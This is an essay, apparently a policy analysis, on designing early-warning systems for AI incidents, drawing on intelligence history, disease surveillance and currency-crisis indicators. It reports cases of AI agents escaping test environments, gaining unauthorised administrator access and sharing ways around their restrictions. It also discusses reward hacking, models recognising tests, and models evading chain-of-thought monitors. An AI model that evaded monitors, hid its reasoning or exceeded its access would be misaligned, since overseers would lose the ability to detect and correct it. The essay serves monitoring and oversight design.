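The US government's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is poorly equipped to receive warnings. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found that it has no permanent head, has stopped publishing its research and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the centre's findings, while others hope the arrangement will bring it more influence and money. Both could happen, since warnings would reach the president more directly but pass through fewer independent people.

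In November, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on a bipartisan bill in Congress that would create a cyber and AI review board (*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). A month earlier, Senators Cantwell and Rounds urged the administration to make safety standards and independent testing mandatory (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). They also wanted agencies to test whether models can escape from closed environments. Such a test is closer to what went wrong in July than a test of hacking skill alone.

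### One centre, one theory

Grabo's account of the Cuban missile crisis shows why a centre is useful. During 1962 some American analysts noticed odd Soviet behaviour that seemed to concern Berlin, while a separate group studied Latin America. The two groups mostly failed to connect their subjects until just before photographs revealed the missiles in Cuba. Much of the research that could have linked the subjects came only after the crisis.

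But a centre can impose a single mistaken theory on everyone, as Israeli military intelligence did in 1973. O'Brien and colleagues limit this danger by centralising only the reporting and leaving separate agencies, each expert in one kind of threat, to decide what a report means. The coordinator still chooses which reports to pass on, so it could filter out the ones that don't fit its expectations. Letting the agencies see a short list of everything it held back would be an easy safeguard.

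The weekly council is more exposed to this problem because it would write one assessment for one official. Asking for the most dangerous plausible explanation would guard against complacency, but clever people can fit a frightening story to almost any set of signs. The KGB's RYAN programme did this, and it didn't depend on clever people believing the story. The council's assessments would include evidence against each scenario, which should help if someone is assigned to look for it.

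### Secrecy and the misuse of reports

Some secrecy is necessary. In the week between the discovery of the Cuban missiles and President Kennedy's announcement, American intelligence could not mention them in any of its usual publications. Coordinated disclosure likewise works only while defenders know more than attackers.

The drawback of secrecy is that outsiders cannot correct mistakes in the findings. If a government test wrongly clears a model, a university researcher who could have spotted the fault has no chance to do so. A reasonable compromise would be for the coordinator to publish each finding once defenders have fixed the weakness, or after a set number of months. Until then, it could publish how many warnings it has issued and how many have proved false.

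Mehta also warns that the government might abuse the system, a danger that other proposals rarely address. Officials could use safety reports to spy on a company's technology, force it to help intelligence agencies or punish it for falling out of favour. Mehta's protections include legal limits on how officials use the data, an oversight board with members from labs and civil society, and a date when the system expires unless legislators renew it. These would make abuse harder but, as Mehta accepts, would not remove the risk.

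### Will companies report less?

O'Brien and colleagues found several reasons for people to keep quiet. Companies feared leaking trade secrets and damaging their reputations, and were unsure whether sharing results with rivals would break competition law. A researcher who got a model to reveal nuclear secrets might commit a crime just by receiving them. If reports also lead to fines, companies have a reason not to look for dangers.

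Gomez and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same reluctance. They favour compulsory reporting because, before harm occurs, the developer is usually the only one who can see the danger and has the least incentive to report it.

These positions are compatible if the penalty is for hiding a problem, not for having one. Suppose a company expects an honest report to cost $1 million in legal work and bad publicity, and a cover-up to cost $50 million if discovered. If the chance of discovery is 1%, the cover-up costs $500,000 on average, so a company that cares only about money will stay silent. If audits and protected whistleblowers raised the chance to 5%, silence would cost $2.5 million on average, more than reporting. Cutting the cost of an honest report to $300,000, perhaps by keeping it confidential, would also make reporting cheaper than silence, even with a 1% chance of discovery.

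Too many reports can also be a problem. O'Brien and colleagues warn that if the law does not clearly define dangerous capabilities, companies may report everything to avoid liability, which would overwhelm the coordinator with paperwork.

### Triggers that companies can game

Banks that calculate their own risks tend to choose assumptions that understate them. Regulators responded by requiring a bank's figure for its risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5% of the figure from a standard formula. If a bank's model gives 40 where the formula gives 100, the bank must use 72.5. Mehta suggests similar protections for AI, including standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, outside audits, and a requirement to publish both the company's score and the standard one.

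AI scores will still be easier to game than a bank's accounts, because a balance sheet has to add up and no such check exists for a model's autonomy. Mehta concedes that the scores could create false assurance, but says trials should test and correct them before anyone relies on them.

Triggers will sometimes misfire even when labs report honestly. Suppose each of five labs has a 10% chance of crossing a dangerous-capability threshold in any quarter, for unrelated reasons. Two or more will cross in the same quarter about 8% of the time, or once every three years. With ten labs, this rises to 26%, or about once a year. A rule triggered whenever two labs cross in the same quarter will therefore pick up more coincidences as the industry grows, and the coordinator would have to adjust it.

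### Minority reports

Grabo observes that in crises the most accurate judgment has often come from a minority. That minority was usually spread across all the agencies, and most people in each agency were wrong. Dissent was customarily recorded in a footnote, but the footnote gave the view of a whole agency, so it left out the minority's view. An AI council would have the same problem if every lab and agency sent one person to present its official view.

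A better dissent channel would let any analyst attach a page to the assessment with their own probability, their reasons and what would change their mind. The official would receive that page unedited. Hired evaluators need something similar, because O'Brien and colleagues found no clear way to settle a disagreement between an evaluator and a developer over how serious a finding is. The evaluator could send the coordinator a separate report.

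The official often would not have to decide whether the majority or a dissenter was right. Suppose the majority puts the chance of a serious incident at 2% and the dissenter puts it at 20%. Under the cost-loss rule, both should support a step that costs 0.5% of the loss it would avert and reject one that costs 50%. They would disagree only about steps that cost between 2% and 20% of the loss, such as a pause that costs 10%, so the official could concentrate on those.

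Minority reports are a weak guide because someone will dissent from almost every assessment. Grabo was writing from long experience, but she did not count the minorities that turned out to be wrong, and an official can always pick the dissenter whose advice is the least trouble to follow. Recording everyone's probabilities and checking them later would show whose dissent deserved attention.

### Actions agreed in advance

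Even an official who believes a warning may lose days deciding what to do about it. Agreeing on the response beforehand saves that time. It also lets people argue about the response's downsides before they know whose product it will affect.

The American government had no such plan for Anthropic's Mythos model. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) recount in *The Next Mythos Moments* that companies with early access warned in the spring that the model could undermine the security of critical infrastructure. The June ban on foreign users ended up taking the model away from defenders too. A plan made in April could have named the defenders who would keep their access. Leicht and Phillips-Robins expect later AI risks to be harder to handle by improvising.

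Agreed actions work best when they are small and easy to reverse. If two labs reported the same weakness, every lab might automatically save its logs and cut the affected agents off from the internet for two days. The restriction would then lapse unless a named official renewed it. With one chance match every three years, each lab would lose less than a day a year to false alarms of this kind. A longer shutdown should need a human decision, because a mistake would do far more harm.

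A plan can cover only the dangers its writers foresaw, so Mehta proposes reviewing the reporting categories at least once a year and allowing emergency changes in between. Companies can also abandon promises they made only to themselves. Mehta points out that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its safety policy replaced commitments to pause with roadmaps and risk reports. A commitment in a contract or a law would be harder to drop when it became expensive to keep.

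## How well warning from several indicators works

A response agreed in advance is useful only if the warnings that trigger it are right often enough. AI has too short a record to show whether they would be. Public health and finance have used warning indicators for decades, and researchers in both fields have compared the warnings with what happened next.

### Flu searches and sewage

Google Flu Trends used internet searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing a doctor with flu-like illness. It was faster than the official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which usually came two weeks late. But between August 2011 and September 2013 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in early 2013 they were more than double the official figure.

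Google's engineers looked through 50 million search terms for the ones that best matched 1,152 official data points. With so many candidates, some will match by luck or because they follow the same calendar. The engineers threw out searches about high-school basketball, which is also popular in winter, but the first version still partly detected winter rather than flu. It completely missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which came out of season. Google also kept changing its search engine. In 2011 it began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who typed in symptoms. Both changes probably increased flu searches even if no more people were ill.

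Projecting forward from official figures that were three weeks old gave better flu estimates than Google's search data did. Combining the two sources worked better still, with an average error about half that of the search data alone and a quarter lower than that of the delayed official data. Google's errors tended to persist from one week to the next, so statisticians could use the late official figures to measure its recent errors and correct for them. An AI company could correct a fast automatic monitor in the same way, by having people read a random sample of transcripts every month.

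Sewage gives health departments a signal that doesn't depend on sick people getting tested. *Long-Term Sewage Survey of SARS-CoV-2, Influenza A and Respiratory Syncytial Virus (RSV)* compared virus levels in Marseille's sewage with diagnoses at the city's public hospitals from 2021 to 2024. Sewage levels of the virus that causes COVID-19 rose 5 days before diagnoses did, and levels of flu virus rose 9 or 10 days before. For RSV, diagnoses rose first.

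The lead time also varies from place to place. *Temporal Alignment of Wastewater Signals with Clinical Indicators of Respiratory Illness Postpandemic* found that sewage generally gave the earlier signal for COVID-19 in Texas. *Correlations between Wastewater Concentrations of Influenza A and Respiratory Syncytial Viruses* covered 18 treatment plants in 10 California counties. Sewage and clinical data there rose and fell together, but neither consistently came first. For influenza A, the gap ranged from 16 days in one direction to 22 days in the other. *Methodic aspects of influenza and respiratory syncytial virus detection in raw wastewater* cites earlier work in which sewage ranged from leading by about ten days to lagging by about a week.

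A signal's lead time therefore varies by disease and place, and a health department has to measure it for each combination. The rule for combining signals also affects how early a warning comes and how often it is false. Marseille would lose the 9 or 10 days that sewage offers if it waited for both sewage and hospital signals before issuing a flu alert. Acting on either signal would keep those days but bring the false alarms of both. The studies compare the signals with each other but do not score a joint alarm, so they do not show which rule is better.

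### Warnings of currency crises

Economists have tested combined indicators more severely. In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998) proposed watching for unusual movements in figures such as exports and the real exchange rate (the exchange rate adjusted for prices). An indicator that crosses its threshold is a warning of a possible currency crisis within 24 months. They count a month as a crisis if a weighted average of the currency's fall and the country's loss of foreign reserves is more than three standard deviations above its mean.

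To score an indicator, they sort past months into four groups.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | *A* | *B* |
| No signal | *C* | *D* |

The noise-to-signal ratio is then

[*B* ÷ (*B* + *D*)] ÷ [*A* ÷ (*A* + *C*)].

The first bracket is the false-alarm rate and the second is the hit rate, so this ratio is the inverse of the likelihood ratio. Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, recalculated the ratios for 23 countries from 1970 to April 1995. The real exchange rate had the best ratio, 0.25, meaning a signal was four times as likely before a crisis as in a quiet period. Share prices had a ratio of 1.59, so a crisis was less likely than usual after they gave a signal. Eight of the original 15 indicators had ratios below 1 and were therefore of some use.

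The method gives each indicator the threshold with the lowest ratio of false-alarm rate to share of pre-crisis months caught, which can be a poor choice. A threshold that catches 40% of pre-crisis months with a false-alarm rate of 10% has a ratio of 0.25. A stricter threshold that catches 5% with a false-alarm rate of 1% has a ratio of 0.20, so the method would select it even though it misses 95% of pre-crisis months.

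Kaminsky later combined the indicators by giving each one that was signalling a weight of 1 divided by its ratio, adding up the weights, and checking how often a total that high had come before a crisis. Multiplying the likelihood ratios, as Bayes's rule does for independent signals, would have exaggerated the danger, because some of the indicators use the same foreign reserve figures. Checking the total against history avoids this problem but requires data on many past crises, and Berg and Pattillo had up to 70.

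They then asked how well the method would have predicted the Asian crisis of 1997. They set the thresholds using data up to April 1995 and applied them to the months that followed.

| Alarm if the estimated probability is above | Pre-crisis months caught | Quiet months with an alarm | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 of 122 (4%) | 1 of 338 (0.3%) | 17% |
| 25% | 31 of 122 (25%) | 52 of 338 (15%) | 63% |

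Even at the lower threshold, the system missed three-quarters of the dangerous months. It was better than guessing, since a crisis followed 37% of alarms and only 24% of months without an alarm. But the alarm's likelihood ratio was about 1.65, less than half that of the real exchange rate alone in the older data. During 1996, the estimated risk stayed below 17% for Thailand and Indonesia, which were about to have crises, and above 30% for Brazil, which was not.

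Berg and Pattillo also tested two rival models, and both failed. One had explained 69% of the variation in how hard the Mexican crisis of 1994–95 hit 20 countries, but the best version they tried explained 5% of the variation in 1997. Another economist later made a few small changes to that model and got good results for 1997, but he already knew what had happened that year.

The record since then is not much better. Edison's *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?* found that an extended version of the method anticipated some of the 1997 and 1998 crises fairly well but had several weaknesses. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) reviews several models that International Monetary Fund staff followed in live use from 1999. One model with a long horizon did well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores. The evidence on another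 was unclear, and two short-horizon models from private firms generally did poorly.

### What carries over to AI

The flu and currency results suggest that combining indicators helps, but less than their performance on old data implies. The same is probably true for AI, where monitor designers also choose among many possible signs with few incidents to check them against. Pairing a fast signal with a slower, more reliable one should help there too.

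The numbers from disease surveillance do not apply directly to AI incidents. Flu season comes every year and a laboratory can confirm who had flu, while an AI incident may go undiscovered for months or forever. An attacker or an AI agent may also try to avoid a monitor, which a virus does not do when sewage is tested. AI also changes too fast for a 24-month window. A skill that doubles every 3.6 months grows about a hundredfold in that time, so a threshold based on models from two years ago would be of little use.

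With so few real incidents to learn from, an AI company has to produce much of its own evidence.

### Replaying past incidents

A replay, or backtest, runs a warning system on the records of a past incident as if the incident were happening now. Testers should use only what people could have known at each point. For example, OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to a package service on 26 June 2026, but staff did not discover this until 5 July. A reviewer replaying the alert of 27 June must not see any mention of the access, even though the logs now contain it.

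Testing a warning system on corrected data can also make it look better than it would have been in use. *Early Warning Systems for Currency Crises with Real-Time Data* tested two kinds of model on eight countries in Latin America and in Central and Eastern Europe. Both were worse at signalling crises with the estimates available at the time than with the revised figures. AI companies therefore need to keep their logs and test scores as first recorded, including any that later proved wrong.

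Designers also have to test the system on incidents they did not use to build it. OpenAI's estimate of how its new monitoring would have handled the Hugging Face break-in does not meet this standard, because the company had tuned the monitors on behaviour it already knew about. A company with six past incidents can tune the system on five, test it on the sixth, and repeat this until it has used each incident as the test once.

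Even a perfect score on so few cases is weak evidence, because a system that catches only 55% of incidents in the long run has about a 5% chance of catching five out of five. Measuring false alarms takes even more data. If a system raises no false alarms in *n* quiet weeks, its true weekly rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 quiet weeks. A company can collect enough data sooner by replaying records from many separate groups of agents, provided that the groups don't all share the same faults.

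### Planted signals and exercises

Planted test signals fill part of the gap, because a company can make as many as it likes. They are most informative when testers follow each one through to a decision. In a hypothetical test, a company plants 40 signs that an agent is leaving its test environment. The monitor flags 36, staff escalate 27 of those, and 9 reach somebody with the power to stop the test. The monitor catches 90% of the signs, but the whole system succeeds on only 22.5%, and the largest loss, 18 signs, comes after staff have recognised the danger.

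Testers should plant combinations of warning signs as well as single ones, because extra evidence can mislead a monitor. In a British simulation reported in Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an AI monitor missed 19% of violations when it read only an agent's actions, but 51% when it also read the agent's reasoning.

Planted signals can be mistaken for real ones. Simulated attack data triggered the American missile alarm of November 1979, so someone outside the team under test should hold a list of the planted signals and be able to call off the response at once. Models may also recognise a test. thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, notes that Google's newest model does this much more often than its predecessors. A company can avoid this problem by planting records in the logs instead of giving a live model a chance to misbehave, though that tests only the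 people and monitors that read the logs.

Exercises test how people respond to the signals. One based on the summer of 2026 might give the research team a report of agents reaching the internet, and give the security team a network alert two weeks later. The organisers would see whether either team called the other, how long it took, and whether anyone stopped the test. In some exercises the signals should have a harmless explanation, or participants will learn always to raise the alarm. Running a few on a Saturday would also be sensible, since most of the attack on Hugging Face took place at a weekend.

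### Which channel saw it first

Real incidents are still the best test of how channels compare, if someone records when each channel detected them. In the Medicare breach, OpenAI's review of its own logs found the breach first, after 54 days, and the government's systems detected nothing. In the Hugging Face attack, the victim noticed first, and OpenAI's monitoring never detected it. A company with only one of these channels would have missed one of the two incidents.

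The order is not always so clear. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes about 18,000 posts that outside researchers found on an obscure German wiki, where AI agents were sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. The agents' activity dropped sharply a day after OpenAI found out, so the company probably knew well before the public did. Clark puts the incident in mid-June, while Mission Local gave May for what seems to be the same one. A record made at the time would settle when the incident happened and whether OpenAI knew before the public.

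### Counting the incidents nobody saw

The same record can also help estimate how many incidents no channel caught. Biologists use a method called capture-recapture to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch more and see what share of the second catch is marked.

For AI, the two catches are the lists of incidents from two channels. Say an automatic monitor finds 60 incidents in a year, staff reports reveal 40, and 12 are on both lists. The monitor found 12 of the 40 incidents that staff reported, or 30%. If it found 30% of all incidents, its 60 must be 30% of the total, so the total is 60 ÷ 0.30, or 200. In general, if the lists contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ incidents and share *m*, the estimate is

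*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*.

The two channels together found 88 different incidents (60 + 40 − 12), so both missed about 112 of the estimated 200. With only 12 matches, the estimated total is imprecise, and chance alone gives it a 95% range of roughly 120 to 270.

Dependence between the channels can cause a larger error. If staff reported 6 of the 12 shared incidents only because they had seen the monitor's alerts, they would have found 34 incidents on their own, with 6 matches, and the estimate would rise to 340. The original estimate can also be too high, if staff don't report what the monitor has already logged. If they left out 12 incidents for that reason, they noticed 52, with 24 matches, and the estimate would fall to 130.

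| How staff reports relate to the monitor | Staff found | On both lists | Estimated total | Seen by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 40 | 12 | 200 | 112 |
| Staff copied 6 from the monitor | 34 | 6 | 340 | 252 |
| Staff left out 12 already logged | 52 | 24 | 130 | 42 |

Every row has 88 found incidents, so the company cannot tell from that total which row is right. It has to ask staff how they learned of each incident.

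Some incidents are also easier to see than others. If 300 more incidents left no trace that either channel could detect, the estimate would still be 200. If both channels notice the same conspicuous incidents, the estimate will usually be too low, so it is safer to treat it as a minimum unless staff are skipping incidents already on the monitor's list. A good way to look for such problems beforehand is to use the test of independence described earlier, which involves checking what data, staff and theory the two signals share.

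The lists must also cover the same kind of incident over the same period. A developer's log of its internal tests and a public incident database would share few cases mainly because they cover different things, so the formula would greatly overestimate the number of missed incidents. Failing to match two entries that describe the same event also inflates the estimate.

### Warnings that people heed

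Suppose a government sees a signal of a currency crisis, raises interest rates and avoids the crisis. Under the scoring table above, that month would count as noise, in group *B*. Berg and Pattillo recognise that governments or their creditors might react to signals, which makes crises harder to predict. Their results probably contain few such cases because the signals method was new, but governments may well have reacted to some of the same figures.

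In AI the problem could be much larger, because a company can stop a test within minutes of an alarm. If its staff always do so, no alarm will be followed by a break-in, and a system that works perfectly will appear to have produced only false alarms. The problem gets worse if the company retrains its monitor on past cases and labels every case without harm as harmless, because the monitor will then learn to ignore the signs that staff acted on.

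One remedy is to score a warning on whether its claim was true instead of on what happened next. A warning that an agent has left its test environment is correct if the agent did leave, even if it attacked no one. Investigators can usually check this from the logs, especially if the person who issued the warning wrote down what they expected to find there.

If 3 of 20 warnings came before real harm, counting only harm gives a success rate of 15%. If investigators then find a real danger behind 8 of the other 17, a harmless explanation for 5, and no clear answer for 4, the true rate is between 11 and 15 out of 20, or 55% to 75%. Publishing that range is more honest than counting the unclear cases as all real dangers or all false alarms.

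The people who issued the warnings should not do this scoring, because they have a motive to count every month without an incident as a disaster averted. By that standard, even RYAN, the Soviet search for signs of an American nuclear attack, would look like a success.

A company could also test whether small interventions help by sometimes withholding them. If it could reasonably respond to a weak alarm by either pausing the suspect agent or only watching it more closely, it could choose between the two at random and compare the results. It should not do this when the alarm is serious or when any harm would fall on outsiders.

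### Indicators that lose their meaning

People can also change what an indicator measures by trying to improve its value, which economists call Goodhart's law. Berg and Pattillo raise a related problem, that a successful warning system might stop working once it is published and people respond to it.

For AI, the main indicator is a model's chain of thought, which can be very useful. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, found that a simple monitor reading a model's reasoning was very effective at catching reward hacking, which means getting a high score without properly doing the task. The reasoning often described quite openly what the model was going to do.

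If training penalises a model for writing in its reasoning that it is taking a shortcut, the model may learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. Judging the model by the shortcuts it mentions would then overstate how much its behaviour has improved.

Google's safety report, quoted by thezvi, says the company avoids "training directly against our monitors" so that reasoning remains informative. Gemini 4 Argon can still often evade a monitor that reads its reasoning when it has an incentive to, but doing so makes it worse at hard tasks. This gives the indicator some protection, because a model that needs to write out its reasoning to solve a problem cannot easily hide that reasoning.

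OpenAI and Anthropic have both accidentally exposed models' reasoning to training. In some training of recent OpenAI models, the AI graders that scored the work could also read the reasoning. OpenAI presented evidence that this had not damaged monitoring, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with its analysis. Anthropic made the same kind of mistake in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, at least its second such incident, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Exposing an indicator to training therefore doesn't always ruin it, but a company needs a way to find out whether it has.

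The overlap between two monitors can show whether one of them is missing more than it used to. For example, one monitor might read the model's reasoning while a second ignores the reasoning and checks which files the model changed. Suppose the second monitor finds 50 shortcuts in spring and another 50 in autumn, after a new round of training. If the first monitor caught 44 of the spring shortcuts but only 32 of the autumn ones, its estimated hit rate has fallen from 88% to 64%. Its alarms would also have become less frequent, which without the second monitor could have looked like the model taking fewer shortcuts. This check keeps working only if the company leaves the second monitor's findings out of training too.
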